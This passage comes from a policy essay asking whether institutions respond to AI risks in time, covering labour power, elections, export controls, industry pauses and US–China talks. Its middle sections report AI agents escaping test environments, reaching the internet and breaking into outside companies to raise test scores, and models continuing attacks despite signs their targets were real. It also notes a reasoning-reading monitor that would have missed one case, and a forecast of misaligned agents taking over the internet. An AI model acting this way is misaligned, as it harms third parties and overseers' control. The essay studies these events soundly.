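Part of this objection is a little unfair, because Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries on the way to collapse, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, protests and revolutions. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken these methods, so showing that people will protest does not refute their argument. Differences between countries help only if a country that restricts AI can keep up with those that do not, which is the problem Dafoe raised about competition. Jedlička's objection that the story is too smooth is stronger. If it is right, the outcome depends on whether people resist while they still have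 the power to win.

#### Machine-breakers and strikers

The Luddites were well organised and still lost. Many in Yorkshire were croppers, skilled and well-paid men who finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears. In 1812 they attacked mills that used machines for this work. The government sent in troops, Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. According to figures quoted by the historian E. P. Thompson, the number of mechanical shears in Yorkshire rose from about 100 in 1806 to 1,462 in 1817. By then, 1,170 of the 3,378 croppers had no work and another 1,445 had only part-time work. The croppers' skills did not protect their jobs once a machine could do the work, so Jedlička may be too hopeful about today's skilled professionals.

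The farm labourers of the Swing Riots were poorer and less organised, but they did better. Hundreds were imprisoned or transported to Australia, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on their former scale for years. Threshing was done in winter, when labour was cheap and parishes had to support the unemployed. Many farmers therefore gained little from the machines and did not fight hard to keep them.

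More recent strikes fit the same pattern. American film and television writers stopped work for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that prevents studios from making them use AI. The studios could not produce new scripts without them. In 1986 more than 5,000 British newspaper printers went on strike against Rupert Murdoch's company. The company dismissed them and kept printing at a new plant in Wapping, in east London, where computers had replaced much of their work. The printers gave up after about a year.

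Workers can keep their bargaining power until machines take over the last of their essential tasks, then lose it suddenly. Suppose a product takes ten steps, all of them essential, and AI can do nine. The people who do the tenth can still stop production. Once AI can do that step too, the employer loses nothing if they strike. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate a similar pattern with a projection based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise during the early years of automation and collapse shortly before it is complete. If this is right, workers would have the least reason to complain while their wages were rising, which is also when they could still win a dispute.

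### Bargaining power in 2026

Labour's share of income is a rough measure of how far an economy depends on people's work. Kulveit and colleagues report that it has stayed near 60 per cent in the United States for over a century. A narrower measure, employees' pay and benefits, was 49.6 per cent of American income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026). 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which this narrower share is below half.

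The two figures are not directly comparable, because the higher one includes some of self-employed people's earnings. The fall fits the hypothesis, but it is weak evidence that AI is replacing workers. The share was already declining before ChatGPT existed, and most American employees still do not use AI every day. High profits at chip companies could also lower the share without anybody losing a job to AI.

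AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64 per cent of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 per cent said AI was developing too slowly. A Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center found that 70 per cent of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area.

The AI industry's spending did not overcome this opinion in the November elections. Leading the Future's super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. A general swing to the Democrats may explain some of these defeats.

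Money did not win for the advocates of stricter rules either. In a Democratic primary in New York, Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Sledge calculates that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending went to close general-election races, which suggests that the groups had learned to avoid attention. Lobbyists can still influence the winners once those winners are in office.

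Opponents of data centres had more success. On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and favoured restrictions or bans in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Five Ohio communities approved complete bans, and four others banned sites that use more than 25 megawatts. Gina Hinojosa, who won the Texas governorship, had called for a halt to new data centres until the legislature could restrict them (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

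These votes are good evidence for Jedlička's view that people will organise, although measures are most likely to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong. They also suggest that people will keep some bargaining power even if AI needs fewer workers, because it needs more land, water and electricity, which local people can often refuse to provide.

But companies can look for another town, and each refusal makes the next town's permission more valuable. Voters mostly complained about electricity, water, noise and land. A ban in one Ohio town protects its residents from those problems, but it doesn't affect what a model trained in Tennessee can do.

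## How institutions have responded to AI so far

Nobody can yet say whether institutions have responded to AI in time. Most of the action on the strongest models dates from June 2026 or later. That summer, several companies found that their models had broken into real computer systems during testing, and some of the people building AI asked governments to help slow its development. The five questions about timing already have partial answers.

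### The disputed date of the first warning

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that a machine might pursue a purpose its operators did not really want, and might act too fast for them to stop it. Few people could have checked this on the computers of the time, but by the end of 2016 they could. That year OpenAI published a demonstration in which an AI trained on a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Earlier that year, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and several colleagues had described in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* how the same kind of mistake could do harm in the real world. The best-known public warnings came in 2023, with an open letter asking for a six-month pause and the scientists' statement about extinction.

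The boat race showed that a trained system can pursue the wrong goal, but not that such a system could be dangerous, so 2016 and 2023 are both defensible dates. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that slowing AI made little sense even in 2023, because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study. Amodei compares studying those models to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria.

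This objection to one response doesn't make the warning less credible. Alignment researchers might have wasted the extra time, but legislators could have used it, since the EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law.

Lasting rules for the strongest models took between two and nine years to arrive, depending on when one dates the warning. President Biden's executive order came within months of the pause letter but lasted less than fifteen months. EU rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

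Exposure to AI grew in the meantime. OpenAI had about twelve times as many weekly users in September 2026 as ChatGPT had in 2023. If the length of tasks models could handle doubled every seven months, the slower of METR's trends, it was about eighty times as great in December 2026 as when the pause letter appeared.

### The June export-control order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government early access to their most advanced models, under a framework he called voluntary. The order was much weaker than an earlier draft, according to the legal publication Lawfare. The White House had invited technology executives to a signing ceremony twelve days earlier but cancelled it hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The version he signed cut the period of early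 access from 90 days to 30.

Ten days later, the government acted much more forcefully. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive goods, to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law institute in New York, describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic had to withdraw both models, which returned on 1 July.

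Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, apparently triggered the decision. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because officials had no formal test or agreed threshold for deciding that a model was too dangerous. They also acted after customers had begun to use the model. The government was already on bad terms with Anthropic, so outsiders could not tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt the company.

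Later in June the administration pressed OpenAI to restrict its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said that officials had not hired the experts they needed because they had earlier dismissed the risks. The result, he said in remarks carried by the business news site PYMNTS, was an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

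The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework for early access is voluntary in name only. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October, reaches a similar view. Developers that have seen a rival's best product become unavailable have good reason to take part.

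The order shows that a government can stop a frontier model within days if it already has a suitable legal power. But the legal publication Just Security describes this approach as part of a wider pattern of executive discretion that bypasses ordinary rulemaking. Such discretion lets officials lift a restriction, as well as impose one, without giving a reason. On 9 September ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups asked the president to publish the framework, which his administration still keeps secret.

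### Models that broke out of their tests

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Nine days later, Anthropic reported similar break-ins in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It had found them in its own records, and it urged other developers to search theirs. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in that case the testers had deliberately given the model internet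 access. Meta and Google also confirmed break-ins, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. A contractor's faulty set-up had connected the models to the internet, and the models had written in their reasoning that the targets were simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on their written reasoning.

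Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, editing the evidence each time to make it clearer that the outside systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more readily but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. A second model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, without checking, that the company was part of the exercise. It was much less likely to proceed when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

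Anthropic now attributes the incidents to the models interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue the task, and to their recklessness in pursuing it. The company also found that the models never adopted goals of their own, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done.

Tests before release had given no warning of behaviour this serious. One type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated, though other monitors would have caught it. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Before doing so, the newer models always stated that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, these runs don't show how they would behave in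 a real environment.

These break-ins did little lasting damage. One Claude model copied a company's user data in bulk and deleted records, which was serious for that company but did not threaten anyone's ability to respond. Developers did take some irreversible steps in 2026, mostly by publishing the weights of capable models.

### The employees' letter and the pauses

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced the company to pause training. He later suggested that developers might have to slow down to give society time to strengthen its defences.

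On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day, more than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

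OpenAI endorsed the letter but placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future", in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter had signatories at several competing companies and probably took more than a week to organise, so the break-in may have added to its support without prompting the letter itself.

OpenAI paused again in August, for about two weeks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company suspended its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, tightened network access across its research systems and began rewriting its safety rules. After a research model later gained limited access to the internet, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026)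 reports that frontier training now runs without any live internet access and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds.

Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule. Lotz (2026) reported the delay on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

Companies could move this fast because the same organisation detected the problem, accepted the cause and had the power to act. This avoided most of the disagreement that lasted half a century over leaded petrol. But each pause bound only the company that chose it, and that company decided when to end it. OpenAI's August changes did not prevent another model from reaching the internet a month later.

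### The White House accord

Amodei published his first call for a slowdown on 12 September. Altman agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported its general direction. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither the president nor Congress was in a hurry to act.

The Trump administration responded on 29 September with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is its term for AI in general). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. At the launch, the vice president praised the choice to work with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order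 and industry accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) was more critical, summarizing the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the six companies and they agreed on several (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

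The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. Still, in January outsiders can see whether each company has an auditor, which is more than they could check in September. The Montreal Protocol was binding from the start, unlike these commitments, though its first terms were also weak.

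### Proposals to pace development

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (30 November 2026) outlined a law for frontier developers with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and wider measures to pace development. The speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases, but he rejected a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

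Other companies made proposals on the same day. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for developers to prove their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control. In a separate policy plan, OpenAI promised to develop voluntary standards with other companies "with or without government support", and to seek international agreement on when development should slow or stop.

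#### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He wrote that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would crush businesses that build small custom models.

A law could answer much of this objection by covering only the most expensive models, which few start-ups can afford to train. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, particularly ones that people can download and alter. If the law covered smaller models too, Sacks's point about costs would be stronger.

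Critics of the industry are suspicious for other reasons. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that the industry should police itself. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reports that lawmakers and White House officials had come to see the industry's leaders as a political liability.

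Amodei's proposals would not all favour Anthropic. A mandatory 90-day wait for all developers would help the leader stay ahead. But powers to block training would most restrict whichever developer was training the strongest model, currently often Anthropic.

#### Would a short wait be enough?

Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) says in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk from AI very small would take many years of slower development. The United States leads China by much less than that, so the group favors pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate a deal with China. If talks failed because China was determined to race, the group would favor resuming research as slowly as possible without losing the race.

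In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland's disagreement with Amodei depends heavily on that assumption. If researchers are a year or two from making powerful AI reliable, a series of short delays might give them enough time.

Even short waits could erase a company's lead if its rivals ignored them. The best closed models are about four months ahead of open ones, many of which are Chinese. Two 90-day waits would use up that lead if each delayed a company's next model by the full 90 days. Dafoe described this competitive pressure, and it is why Amodei's own plan ends with coordination between governments.

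### Talks between the United States and China

Early in the summer, such coordination looked unlikely. Brookings (2026) described a widening divide between the two countries at international AI meetings, including a United Nations dialogue in Geneva in July.

During a Chinese state visit in September, the US and Chinese governments announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). When President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but did not say what they were. China's account of the meeting said that the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

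US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. None of the written statements include that promise, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026).

A channel for reporting incidents could still be useful. If an escaped model attacked Chinese systems, American officials could explain the attack before anyone assumed it was deliberate. The direct link that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis served a similar purpose. But the AI channel does not limit what either country builds.

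### Have institutions acted in time?

The table gives the main American measures of 2026.

| Measure | What prompted it | Legal force | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control order, 12 June | Report of a jailbreak | Binding | 19 days |
| OpenAI's August pause | A model reached outside systems | Company decision | About two weeks |
| OpenAI's September pause | A model reached the internet | Company decision | 11 days |
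| White House accord, 29 September | Break-ins and calls for limits | Voluntary | Still running |
| Anthropic's training delay | Concern about pace and safety | Company decision | Six weeks |

These responses offer a good deal of support for the view that institutions will adapt. Companies disclosed embarrassing failures within weeks of one another and stopped valuable work. The White House brought six competitors into one agreement ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, compared with five months for the Chernobyl conventions and thirteen years for the ozone treaty. The companies and the White House acted while the damage was still minor.

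It is also too early to count the missing legislation as a failure. Less than five months have passed since the July disclosures, and the American drug law of 1938 came the year after the poisonings that prompted it.

Those who expect institutions to act late can reply that almost nothing in the table binds anyone today. The only binding measure ended after 19 days, the pauses are over, and companies can leave the accord. The longer-lasting rules in Europe and California came before the break-ins and did not prevent them. VandeHei and Allen counted no new American laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. They also cite reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' strongest internal models are no longer safe to release. If so, institutions are responding to capabilities that already exist.

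How much this matters depends on how soon AI could become dangerous. In September 2026 Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027, a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's could be capable of taking over the entire internet. Nobody can check that forecast in advance. If it is roughly right, a law that took as long as the AI Act would come years too late, and even one as quick as Europe's ban on nudification apps might not be in place by March. There is time for ordinary legislation if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about slow adoption and external limits.

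Responses so far have been fast where a few companies could act alone or a government already had export controls. Measures that need several parties to agree have moved slowly or remain vague. This pattern supports the optimists on accidents that one company can contain, but offers them less support on dangers that require competing companies or countries to hold back together.

### Do warning shots work?

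Barnett's argument that regulation will tighten assumes that people will learn from the failures of weaker systems. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expected little from such failures. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), he pointed out that even COVID-19 had not led governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. The United States stopped funding much of this work in July 2026, more than six years after the pandemic began. The decision counts against the strongest version of his pessimism, but the delay supports his worry about timing.

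In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research, described how people might explain away a warning. *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* discusses a hypothetical case in which a company catches its model trying to escape. Some staff want to shut the model down, but others answer that this was one odd event, that the model may have been imitating fiction, and that competitors will carry on regardless.

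Anthropic's July 2026 account put the blame mainly on the test set-up. Amodei writes that people can easily dismiss the OpenAI break-ins because nobody was hurt and the damage was small, or because they see only one company's mistake. But the developers did not simply carry on, which is what Shlegeris's sceptics would have advised. Amodei says the break-ins and AI's growing part in its own development convinced him to call for a slowdown. Because both happened in the same summer, nobody can say how much effect the break-ins had by themselves.

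Reasonable people can draw different conclusions from the same incident. Suppose two officials each think there is a 10 per cent chance that current training makes models dangerously reckless. One thinks the break-ins were three times as likely if this is true as if it is false, so her odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9 and her estimate rises to 25 per cent. The other thinks any model ordered to attack a target would have done the same on a wrongly connected network. He therefore considers the break-ins equally likely either way, and his estimate stays at 10 per cent.

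Anthropic's later experiments are directly relevant to their disagreement, because Mythos 5 mostly carried on when there were stronger signs that its targets were real. The faulty connection alone can't easily explain that. But the experiments took weeks and required the full records and access to the model, and by the time they were done, most people had already heard the simpler explanation.

The economist Milton Friedman wrote that what people do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around". The ideas that spread most quickly in 2026 came from people who had been working on them before the break-ins. Amodei modelled his embedded evaluators on the resident supervisors that banks already had, and METR had staff who could fill the role. Most of those who reacted strongly had already been worried. Altman is a partial exception, since he had signed the 2023 statement about extinction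 but was also a leading advocate of faster progress. Sacks still did not support Amodei's law after the break-ins, and the administration still preferred voluntary measures.

The 2026 evidence therefore best fits the view that warning shots mainly help people who are ready to interpret them. But this evidence comes from small incidents, and a larger one might persuade many more people, as Chernobyl did. People also have to notice a warning shot before it can persuade them. The earliest of Anthropic's four break-ins happened in January, six months before OpenAI's disclosure, and prompted no response because nobody found it until August.
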